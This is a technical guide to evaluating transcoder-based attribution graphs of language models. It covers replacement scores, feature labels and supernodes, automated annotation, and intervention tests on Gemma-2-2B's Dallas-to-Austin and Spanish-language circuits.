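Published scores vary too much to set a pass mark. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Llama-3.2-1B. Those are well above the scores for the 18-layer model's "Examiner interviews" graph, but the models, prompts and transcoders all differ. Comparisons are more informative when only the transcoder changes.

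For the August 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues trained several types of transcoder on GPT-2, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and scored their unpruned graphs on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored better than per-layer ones with a similar number of active features, though the per-layer scores were "not dramatically worse". Results on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model were similar.

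The same researchers then tried to improve a set of per-layer transcoders that have skip connections, which add a linear path from a layer's input to its output. They fine-tuned the transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions, made without error terms, closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The share of MLP output that the transcoders failed to reproduce rose only slightly, from 0.226 to 0.23, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

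The fall in the score is small and comes from one set of transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they may have given too little weight to reproducing each layer. Even so, a large improvement on one measure brought no improvement on the other two, possibly because errors at different layers can cancel out before the model predicts a token. The prediction is then good, but every layer still has a large error term, which lowers the replacement score. So readers can't judge how much of a particular graph consists of errors just from how well the replacement model matches the original's outputs.

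Skip connections on GPT-2 also made the transcoders better at reproducing each layer without raising the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers. Of the four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the one that reproduced the layers worst came second on replacement score. The paper attributes this to that design's larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360 for the top-scoring design, which gave influence more paths to follow. More active features can therefore raise the score while making the graph harder to read, so a replacement score means little without the number of active features.

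Nor is there an easy fix in training transcoders for the score itself. Draye and colleagues tried and got unstable, noisy results.

### What a well-scoring graph can still miss

The graph treats the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't show that a model can find the right word by attending to whatever followed "Aunt" last time.

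The replacement and completeness scores don't measure whether a graph explains the model's attention patterns. Error nodes cover only the MLP layers, so a small model with attention layers but no MLP layers would have none. Both scores would be 1 on every prompt, even though the graph would show nothing about how the model computed its attention patterns.

When Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about what year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues needed further work to find three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial part. They say that in many other cases frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless".

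Even where attention only carries information, a single edge in a standard attribution graph can merge the contributions of many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) into one number. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces the heads that carry the effects between features in GPT-2. In one comparison, it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution, but only five after extra training made the model's attention sparse.

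By default, the graph includes only active features. A feature that another feature switched off has no node and doesn't affect either score, even if it would otherwise have changed the answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay inactive when a question is about someone it recognises. Explaining why it answers such a question, and sometimes makes up the answer, requires knowing what switched those features off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active in only some of the prompts. A checker can do the same by generating a second graph, but has to guess which contrasting prompt to use.

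Pruning evaluates each node separately, so it can remove an important path made of many weak nodes. Suppose that one path to the answer runs through a single feature with 20% of the total influence, and another runs through 40 features with 0.5% each. Both paths matter equally, but pruning at the default threshold can remove the second completely. A pruned graph is therefore biased towards mechanisms that the transcoder happens to concentrate in a few features.

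One number for a whole graph doesn't show which steps the errors affect. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many of their cases error nodes were "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. Even a graph with a better average can have this problem at the step a claim depends on.

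Neither score can reveal a transcoder that reproduces a layer's output by a different method from the model's own.

### Graphs that include attention

The graphs that Neuronpedia added for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026 address the first of these gaps. OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers and calls the result a complete replacement model. It replaces attention with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced. Lorsa describes an attention layer with a small number of active features, as a transcoder does for an MLP layer. Lorsa features appear in the graph as triangles, and transcoder features appear as circles.

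When a user selects a triangle, the page shows example texts for that feature. Hovering over a word in the examples displays the attention pattern, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

The list of what drove the attention has two forms, because attention depends on a match between two positions. The position that is looking supplies a query, the position it might look at supplies a key, and the strength of the match is their product. Each is roughly a sum of contributions from features, so the product is a sum over pairs:

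score = Σₐ Σᵦ (query part of feature a) · (key part of feature b)

If 100 features are active at each of two positions, they form 10,000 pairs. Neuronpedia lists the top pairs and the top "marginal" contributors, presumably single features whose effects are summed over all possible partners. If the usual explanation of the "Aunt Sally" example is right, a top pair should combine a feature for "this word is Aunt" at the end of the text with one for "the previous word was Aunt" on "Sally". Readers can't test that prediction with a standard graph.

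Lin and colleagues illustrate the new graphs with the Dallas prompt. The position of the features in the Gemma graph suggests that attention carries the result from "Dallas" to the last word. In a Qwen graph, a checker can select the attention nodes at the last word and see which features caused them to attend to "Dallas". The result would apply to Qwen, though, and Gemma may work differently.

These graphs also have errors. The paper that introduced Lorsa has an appendix on its "dark matter", the usual name for what a sparse replacement fails to capture. Because these graphs approximate two kinds of layer instead of one, their replacement scores aren't comparable with those of standard graphs. A lower score may only mean that the graph is meant to explain more of the computation.

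### Before trusting a pinned subgraph

A subgraph needs its own score, because the diagram doesn't explain anything the author left out. Suppose the toy graph's feature is really two features, one labelled "Texas" that supplies 0.4 of the logit's input and an unlabelled one that supplies 0.3. Each gets 0.8 of its input from the token. The full graph still has a replacement score of 0.56. If the author pins only "Texas", the other feature counts as error, and the subgraph's score falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

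Birardi scored subgraphs for two prompts about capital cities using Neuronpedia's versions of the two measures, and got about 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. Those subgraphs came from an automated method that can keep hundreds of features. A subgraph pinned by hand will usually be much smaller and will probably score lower.

The Dallas link has 22 pinned feature nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which describes a pipeline like Birardi's, ranks features by influence and keeps those that make up 95% of the total, typically 200 to 700 features out of 600 to 5,000. If the Dallas graph is typical, its author pinned between 3% and 11% of the influential features. Those 22 features could account for a much larger share of the influence, because a few features often have most of it, but readers can't tell from the link alone.

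A subgraph can score low even when the claim based on it is sound. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left their displayed subgraphs unscored because these omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Sorting the unpinned nodes by influence and looking at the top ten or so is more informative than the score. The omission is harmless if those nodes are all boring, but if one suggests a different route to the answer, the author should have mentioned it.

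The checker should then look at the inputs to the nodes that the claim depends on. For the Dallas claim, those nodes are the Texas features and the "Austin" logit. If error nodes supply most of the input to the Texas features, the graph gives little evidence that the word "Dallas" activated them, even if the overall score is good.

The coverage a claim needs depends on its wording. One well-tested path is enough to support "the model uses a Texas step on this prompt", even if most of the graph remains unexplained. "The model mainly uses a Texas step" is a claim about the step's share of the influence, which a checker can estimate from the edge weights. The checker calculates the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin", deletes the Texas features without rescaling the remaining weights, and calculates it again. In the toy graph with two features, the influence of "Dallas" drops from 0.56 to 0.24,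 so 57% of it passed through "Texas". This calculation excludes the 44% of the influence that comes from error nodes, and some of that may belong to either route.

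## Checking the labels and groupings

The share of influence that passes through the "Texas" supernode means little unless its six features represent Texas. If some of them respond to Dallas but to no other Texan city, the calculated share is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. Edge weights can't show whether the labels are right, because people and language models assign the labels after reading evidence about each feature.

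### How a feature gets its label

Annotators mostly use the texts on which a feature is most active, with the activating tokens highlighted, and the feature's promoted tokens, which are the tokens whose logits it raises most directly. Neuronpedia's machine-written descriptions are based on the same evidence.

Someone labelling a feature from its activating texts can focus on the wrong word. Lin gives the example of feature 20/14110 in the Gemma Scope transcoders. Neuronpedia's older labelling method, which relied mainly on the activating tokens, described it as "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the description. In the sampled texts, the token right after the activating one was always "8". The newer method lists those next tokens separately and labels the feature "say 8".

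Promoted tokens would not have helped here, because Lin reports that they had nothing to do with the number 8. That also leaves some doubt about the new label, since the feature may raise the logit of "8" indirectly, through later layers, or may only recognise contexts in which an 8 comes next. The opposite happened with feature 21/5943 from the Dallas link, where the older method produced a jumble of topics from the activating tokens, but the promoted tokens were all cities.

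Both kinds of evidence describe a feature only at the token where it is active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "locality bias" in *ADAG*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained an individual neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In the Dallas graph, the bias also affects the output side. A Texas feature's promoted tokens show its direct effect on the word after "Dallas", but the claim is about the word after "is".

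A feature can also promote something different from what activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to describe both for features in Gemma-2-2B. Of 215 features for which both descriptions passed their tests, 70.7% promoted something different from what activated them. One responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These features came from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at one point in a model instead of imitating a layer, so the proportion may be different for transcoder features. Still, a single label can clearly leave out either what activates a feature or what it promotes.

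Labels are also very short, so many features end up sharing one. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and finds only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" covering 101 features. Features with the same label may function quite differently, so the label is a weak reason to merge them.

### What a supernode can hide

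An annotator who merges features is claiming that they play the same role on the graph's prompt. That can be reasonable even if the features behave differently on other prompts, but a shared label can also hide differences that matter to the claimed mechanism.

The features in a supernode may respond to different senses of the same word. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) lists sample descriptions from a Gemma graph of the Dallas prompt. One feature is active on the word "capital", mainly in texts about finance and production. If an annotator put it in a "capital" supernode, the group would mix capital cities with financial capital. Another feature is active on the names of states and promotes the word "governor". Annotators would group it with the state features if they went by the texts that activate it, but probably not if they went by the tokens it promotes.

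Features in a group can have similar inputs but push the output in opposite directions. Arora and colleagues measured how often clustering algorithms group such features together when they divide graphs of capital-city prompts into 64 groups. With k-means, 10.3% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects on every output considered, and with another standard method, 22.5% did. With their own method, which requires features to be similar in both inputs and outputs, 0.0% did.

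Arora and colleagues worked with neurons, but a checker can look for the same conflict among transcoder features because the edges in a graph file have signs. Suppose one feature in a group adds 4 to the "Austin" logit and another subtracts 3. Their total effect is 1, so both look unimportant. A checker can see the conflict by listing each feature's edges separately.

The Dallas link has a supernode labeled "capital cities / say a capital city". The label combines two different steps, representing capital cities and making the model name one. Patel and colleagues instruct their automated annotator never to merge the two. The supernode's four features range from layer 7 to layer 21, so a second reader might well split it.

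The Texas supernode contains six features spanning layers 4 to 20, and grouping them hides any edges between them. If the later features get most of their input from the earlier ones, the six are closer to one signal passed along than to six separate pieces of evidence.

### A blind second reading

A checker who has read the paper already expects to find Texas, so someone else should do the relabelling:

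1. The checker lists the distinct pinned features (21 in the Dallas link), adds a similar number of unpinned features from the same graph as decoys, and shuffles the list. Deleting the `supernodes` parameter from the address is not enough, because the graph page can still show machine-written descriptions.
2. The second reader writes down what activates each feature and what it promotes, without seeing the prompt. Only then does the reader see the prompt and group the features.
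3. The checker tests the labels on new texts, some with the concept and some without it.
4. The checker reveals the author's labels and compares the two groupings.

The decoys help show whether a label is too broad. If the second reader also labels several of these unpinned features "Texas", either the author left out part of the mechanism or the evidence is too vague to support the label.

For the third step, Liu and colleagues have a useful pair of measures. Act is the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature's activation is above a threshold. Bnd is the share of near-miss texts, about something similar but outside the label, on which it is not. They combine the two into one score:

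score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Suppose a "Texas" feature is active on 9 of 10 texts about Texas, but also on 4 of 10 about Oklahoma or Louisiana. Act is then 0.9, Bnd is 0.6 and the score is 0.72. Liu and colleagues require both Act and Bnd to reach 0.8, so the label fails because Bnd is too low. "Southern states" might be a better label.

The choice of texts determines what we can learn from the test. For the Dallas claim, the most useful texts are some that mention Houston or San Antonio without the word "Texas" and others that mention Tulsa or Phoenix. A feature that is active on "Dallas" but not on "Houston" is a Dallas feature, whatever its label. A feature can also respond to both the city and the state. One that Patel and colleagues describe is labeled "Dallas (city)" but also responds, more weakly, to Texas and Texan counties.

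Feature 21/5943 could be labeled "capital cities" or just "cities". To choose between them, a checker could compare the feature's activation at the end of "The capital of Texas is" and "The largest city in Texas is". If the activations are similar, the broader label is safer. These tests only show when a feature is active, so the checker would have to intervene on the feature to find out how it affects the answer.

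The checker can compare the two groupings by counting the pairs of nodes on which they agree. The 19 grouped nodes in the Dallas link form 171 pairs, and the author's supernodes put 33 of those pairs together. Suppose the second reader's grouping differs only in splitting the six Texas features into groups of four and two. That reader puts 25 pairs together, so the two groupings agree on 163 of the 171 pairs, or 95%.

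Most of that agreement comes from pairs that both readers kept apart, which is easy to achieve. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones:

index = (25 − 4.8) / (29 − 4.8) ≈ 0.83

Here 25 is the number of pairs that both readers grouped together, 4.8 is the number expected by chance (33 × 25 / 171), and 29 is the average of 33 and 25. Where the readers disagree matters more than the number, though. Splitting the "capital" group would hardly affect the claim, but splitting the Texas group into Texas and Dallas features could undermine it.

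### Grouping features by their responses to new prompts

Birardi first posted his probe-prompting method in November 2025. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a later version. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes, which are short texts with similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then records where each feature is most active on every probe, and fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles:

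- A single-word detector peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", close to the word X, and is in layer 7 or later.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the text, without a sharp peak.
- A concept feature typically peaks on several related content words.

The program merges features that have the same role and name, and leaves out features whose role or name varies too much across the probes.

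One prompt is not enough to label a feature. On the Dallas prompt, feature 20/74108 of the cross-layer transcoders peaks on "is", with an activation of only 3.6, and looks like a detector for that word. On a probe ending "is the capital city", it reaches about 63 on "the", just before "capital", so under the rules it counts as a feature for saying "capital".

Birardi and Paulo's graph of the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features after filtering, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. They compared the result with the human-annotated Dallas link, whose subgraph has a replacement score of 0.30 and a completeness score of 0.70, both well below the automated subgraph's scores. These differences are weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because the automated subgraph has about twenty times as many features and comes from a cross-layer graph, while the link most likely uses per-layer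 transcoders.

A fairer way to compare labels is to test whether the features they pick out change the model's answer as expected. Birardi and Paulo used labels to choose features that would make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the 49 states other than Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automated labels, 38 with the human labels and none with shuffled labels.

The rules depend on thresholds that Birardi and Paulo adjusted by hand on pilot cases. They acknowledge that they did not formally test how much the thresholds matter, but they report in an appendix that moving any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The use of only four roles is a simplification and is harder to defend, because clustering algorithms that were not given a number of groups found 8 to 13 in the same measurements.

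All the results come from one model answering English factual questions with one intermediate step. The method failed on a French prompt until the researchers gave it a list of French function words. The probes contain no near misses, so the method can label a feature "Texas" without checking that it stays inactive on Oklahoma. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near misses in future work.

### Having a language model annotate the graph

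Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead of probes. The model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, sorts the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

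The test used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about states and half about countries. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, the right features were present but the model did not group them. The third graph had no such features after pruning, and the model did not create a supernode for them. That is reassuring, but one graph is too few to estimate how often the method finds a step that isn't there.

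Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human ones on 15 annotated graphs that accompany circuit-tracer, which do not include the Dallas graph. They had a language model write a description of each group and gave a judge model two tests. In the feature test, the judge had to use the features' descriptions to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features. They did not measure how much their groups overlapped with the human ones.

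| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Human groups | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |

The automated groups are well ahead only on the feature test. That test uses machine-written descriptions, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups from descriptions of the same kind, so it had an advantage over the human annotators. On the text test, which uses the underlying texts, the human and automated groups are about equal. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups are slightly ahead, at 72.0% against 70.9%. The results support saying that the automated groups are as coherent as the human ones, but not that they are more coherent.

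A coherent group can still be uninformative. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. When Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of the 1,885 supernode names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A high score is therefore not evidence that a grouping captures how the model reaches its answer.

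The method also ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges between features. It could not detect, for example, that the Texas features in the Dallas link are all at the "Dallas" token.

Automated annotation costs little, so it is useful for finding graphs worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia (the conference's abstract of *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives the number as 200) and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting they were. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs by hand and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

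### How independent an automated reading is

An automated annotator that has not seen the author's supernodes may still be biased toward the groups the author expected to find. GPT-5 mini receives the full prompt when it describes features, and also the studied model's top three predictions when it groups them. Its training data surely included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions are to name groups after the feature descriptions, not the prompt, but also to keep groups that represent an intermediate reasoning step. It could therefore favor a Texas group for much the same reasons as a human author looking for a Texas step.

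The evidence also overlaps, because Patel and colleagues take their activating texts from Neuronpedia, where a human annotator would find them too. If the texts are misleading, as with the "say 8" feature, both readings can be wrong in the same way. Probe prompting is more independent in this respect because it collects new activations and applies fixed rules to them, but a language model that has read the prompt still chooses the concepts to probe.

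A second language model is a weaker check than it seems, because different models learn from much of the same text. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on 87.1% of decisions about whether a description of a feature's output effects was good enough. This suggests that the decisions don't depend on one model's quirks, but the two models could still share a bias.

A checker can test whether the prompt influences the labels by giving the annotator the features from the Dallas graph with a prompt about Oakland. If the annotator still finds a Texas group, the label probably comes from the features. If it finds a California group instead, its labels for the original prompt are very weak evidence of what the features represent.

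### How far human annotators agree

No published study appears to have measured how often two people independently annotating the same attribution graph choose the same supernodes. Patel and colleagues compare a single human annotation of each of the 15 reference graphs with an automated one, so their comparison doesn't measure agreement between people.

The closest evidence is about single features. Two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study independently rated 40 features. They agreed closely on whether an interpretation was plausible, with a kappa of 0.841 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on how a feature's inputs related to its outputs, giving the same answer for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. In both tasks, they judged existing descriptions. Labelling features from scratch and then grouping them leaves more room to differ, so agreement on supernodes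 is probably lower.

Other studies compare people with language models. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three annotators predicted when 30 features would be active, and GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time. Arora and colleagues had one expert describe eight hand-made supernodes from a Texas graph, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. The expert and an automated annotator were about equally good at describing what activated the groups, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The expert scored 0.65 for describing the groups' effects on the output, and the automated annotator scored 0.81, though it had 20 attempts at each description and kept the best.

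A mismatch between an author's supernodes and a second reader's is hard to interpret without a measure of how closely annotators usually agree. An adjusted Rand index of 0.6 could mean that the author's grouping is unusual, or it could be typical for two careful annotators.

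## Regenerating the graph and testing it by intervention

Two annotators can agree that six features represent Texas without knowing whether the model uses those features to reach "Austin". A checker can test this by changing the features' activations in the running model and seeing whether the answer changes. This requires each feature's original activation, which the shared link doesn't contain and the graph file may omit. The checker has to run the model anyway, so regenerating the graph at the same time adds little work.

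### Regenerating the graph

For the Dallas link, the procedure in circuit-tracer is as follows:

1. Load the model and the transcoders. One command does both, given the model's name (`google/gemma-2-2b`) and a transcoder collection. The identifiers in the link point to Gemma Scope, which Hanna and colleagues shorten to `gemma` in their code.
2. Run the prompt without making a graph, and write down the probabilities of the top few tokens. If they are far from the published ones, the checker probably has the wrong model or the wrong prompt and should fix that first.
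3. Generate the graph from the same prompt, with the author's limits on logit and feature nodes, and save it before pruning.
4. Prune it with the author's thresholds. "Default settings" is too vague a description here. The example code in the paper has an edge threshold of 0.95, while the command-line default that Hanna and colleagues list on the library's PyPI page is 0.98.
5. Match the nodes of the two graphs by identifier, then compare the weights of the edges between them.
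6. Copy the supernodes from the link, drop any token and logit nodes, and intervene on the remaining features.

The 22 pinned feature nodes are the place to start the comparison, because the claim depends on them. If all 22 reappear with similar edge weights, it hardly matters that some faint nodes elsewhere differ. If they don't, the kind of difference often suggests the cause:

| What differs | Likely cause |
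|---|---|
| The list of tokens | A stray space or a different opening marker |
| Nearly all the feature indexes | Different transcoders |
| Only the weaker nodes | Pruning thresholds, or the limit on feature nodes |
| Mainly the error nodes | A different version of the library |
| The last decimals of the weights | Numerical precision |

The library's change log, Decode Research's *Releases*, lists several changes that can alter a graph. Since version 0.2.0, from August 2025, the library has always added the beginning-of-text marker and ignored it in the attribution. The Dallas graph may predate that version, so small differences at position 0 would not be surprising. Until version 0.3.1, from January 2026, the library also miscalculated error nodes for transcoders with skip connections, making those nodes too large in some Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 graphs. Someone who regenerates one of those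 graphs today will probably get a better replacement score than its author did, even if neither made a mistake.

### Hardware and current limits

The whole Dallas test can run on the free graphics cards in Google Colab, a service that runs code notebooks in the browser, because they have the 15 GB of memory that Gemma-2-2B needs. Hanna and colleagues say that the demonstration notebook for Llama-3.2-1B requires the user's own graphics card, and they tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 transcoders require the NNSight backend, a second way of running the library that is still experimental and uses more memory.

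The library limits prompt length only indirectly, through its default maximum of 7,500 feature nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features per token for their transcoders. At that rate, a prompt of about 75 tokens would reach the limit, and with denser transcoders a shorter prompt would. Users can raise the limit if they have enough memory.

Neuronpedia can be used without one's own hardware, but its limits are tighter. When Lin introduced Qwen3-4B graphs in August 2025, prompts could have at most 64 tokens, a limit he planned to raise. The April 2026 announcement of Qwen3-1.7B graphs by Lin and colleagues doesn't give a limit, but pasting in a long prompt is the quickest way to find the current one. The PyPI page mentions interventions in the browser only for Gemma-2-2B, so interventions on other models will probably require code.

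### Turning a supernode into an intervention

In circuit-tracer, an intervention on one feature consists of the layer, the position, the feature's index and its new value, in that order. The link puts the index before the position, so the Texas feature `20_15589_9` becomes (20, 9, 15589, new value). Keeping the link's order would target position 15589, which doesn't exist in the 11-token prompt.

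The new value is the feature's activation, so to multiply a feature by −4, the checker first reads its activation on the prompt, say 6, and then sets it to −24. If a supposed Texas feature has an activation of zero, the checker is probably using the wrong transcoders, and multiplying by −4 would change nothing.

Hanna and colleagues set the California features to 10 times their "original value". Those features are presumably inactive on the Dallas prompt, so the original value must be the one from the Oakland prompt. They specify the position of "Dallas" for the Texas features but give no position for the California ones, so the natural choice is to use the same position.

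### Iterative, constrained and direct-effects patching

Patching means changing a feature's value and running the rest of the model. The library offers three versions, which differ in how much of the model can respond to the change.

Iterative patching changes one feature, then recalculates the features that depend on it, layer by layer. This captures all the effects on later features, but each recalculation passes through the transcoders again, and their errors can build up.

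Constrained patching holds every MLP output within a chosen range of layers at its original value, apart from the change the checker makes. After that range, the model's own MLP layers respond normally. Ameisen and colleagues developed this version partly to avoid counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice. If such a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 2's output helps produce layer 3's, adding the feature's effect at both layers would exaggerate it.

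Direct-effects patching measures only the feature's direct contribution, excluding any changes it causes in other features. It is like constrained patching with a range that covers the rest of the model.

An invented example shows how the choice can change the verdict. Suppose a Texas feature in layer 16 adds 1 to the "Austin" logit directly and another 3 through a "say Austin" feature in layer 20. The checker switches the Texas feature off:

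| Patching | Can "say Austin" respond? | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-effects | No | −1 |
| Constrained, layers 16 to 21 | No | −1 |
| Constrained, layers 16 to 17 | Yes | −4 |
| Iterative | Yes | About −4, plus transcoder errors |

All four results are correct measurements, but only the last two test the route through "say Austin", so a small effect in either of the first two rows is not evidence against it. If iterative patching changes the answer and constrained patching doesn't, the effect may depend on features inside the range or come from accumulated transcoder errors. If only constrained patching changes the answer, features inside the range may be compensating when iterative patching lets them respond.

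Ameisen and colleagues recommend constrained patching for checking a graph's edges because it changes fewer things at once. Hanna and colleagues also used it for Dallas, but the library defaults to iterative patching, so a checker who keeps the default runs a different test.

In such a test, if feature A feeds feature B in the graph, suppressing A will almost always lower B, because the edge calculation and the intervention both use the same fixed attention patterns and decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get this first effect "for free". Real evidence comes from the later effects on the features that depend on B and on the final answer.

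### The Dallas test

Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the California features to 10 times their original value, and used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21. The paper charts the five most likely next tokens before and after:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | Below 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
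| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Texas | 4.1% | Below 4.1% |
| Fort | 3.6% | Below 4.1% |

Before the intervention, "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento". Afterwards, "Sacramento" was about 3.5 times as likely as "Austin", so the ratio changed by a factor of more than 40. The probabilities of "not" and "the" hardly changed, which suggests that the intervention did not simply disrupt the model. "San" is presumably the start of San Francisco, San Diego or San Jose. If so, the California features promote other Californian cities as well as the capital.

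The chart gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". This may well be a real prompt rather than a mistake, because Lindsey and colleagues show a Gemma-2-2B graph for the same wording without "Fact:". A checker who uses the chart's version has to move the Texas interventions from position 9 to position 6.

The layer range also helps identify which transcoders produced these numbers. Hanna and colleagues say they chose layers 16 to 21 because the range is late enough for all the features to have an effect. In the linked graph, the Texas features are in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. If the transcoders were per-layer, only three of these six features would have an effect in an intervention on layers 16 to 21, whereas all six would if they were cross-layer. The explanation therefore makes sense only for cross-layer transcoders, which suggests that the paper's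 text describes the intervention correctly and the link leads to a graph made with a different set of transcoders.

So a checker can either load the 2.5-million-feature transcoders, generate new graphs for Dallas and Oakland, and find the Texas and California features again, or keep the link's features and start the range at layer 4. The second option is a valid test of the claim, but there is no reason to expect exactly 30.3% for "Sacramento".

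Because the range ends at layer 21, only the MLP layers from 22 to 25 can change in response. In the linked graph, all four "capital cities / say a capital city" features are in layers 7 to 21. If the cross-layer graph is similar, these features probably couldn't pass on much of the change in the published test. The test showed that state features influence which capital the model names, but it was a weak test of the steps in between.

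### Suppressing one step at a time

The Dallas test changed two things at once, so the result can't show how much the Texas features contributed. "Austin" might have lost its lead because the checker suppressed the Texas features, because California at 10 times its usual strength outweighed everything else, or for both reasons.

On Neuronpedia, Lin suppressed the Texas and "capital" supernodes separately. Suppressing the Texas supernode changed the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing the "capital" supernode changed it to "Texas". In another test, he added a California feature to the Dallas graph and got "Sacramento".

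The first two results are more persuasive together. The model still named a capital without the state, and it named the state without the "capital" step. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The claim doesn't explain why the capital was Albany, though, so a checker who gets another wrong capital, such as "Sacramento" or "Phoenix", has still replicated the result.

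Adding California features shows that the later layers can turn a state into its capital when someone supplies the state, but it doesn't show that they normally get the state from the Texas features.

### The Spanish test

Gemma-2-2B normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". Hanna and colleagues set the features they had labelled "Spanish / non-English text" to −2 times their original values at every position after the opening marker, and kept them there during generation. The continuation became "basket for the Boston Celtics".

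The topic stayed basketball while the language changed, as expected if the model represents topic and language separately. Spanish speakers also use "basket" for the sport, so the switch to English only becomes clear at "for the".

The test is weaker evidence about how the model chose its language. Of the 13 Spanish features in the link, 12 are in layers 20 to 25, the last six layers of the model. Features that late probably act mostly by raising the logits of particular words. If these features promote Spanish words, suppressing them will produce less Spanish. The result supports the label but does not show how the model recognised that the prompt was in Spanish.

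The paper also shows only one continuation with the intervention and one without, both generated by random sampling. Generating a hundred of each and counting how many are in Spanish would take little extra time on a model this small.

### What a changed answer leaves undecided

Multipliers such as −4 and 10 make a large change. The total change to the model's activations at one layer is

Δ = Σᵢ (new aᵢ − old aᵢ) · dᵢ

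where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is the decoder vector it writes to that layer. Switching a feature off changes its activation by −a, while multiplying it by −4 changes it by −5a, which is five times as much. Transcoder features are also never negative on their own, so no ordinary prompt could produce the value −4a. The model may react to such a push in ways that have little to do with how it handles normal text.

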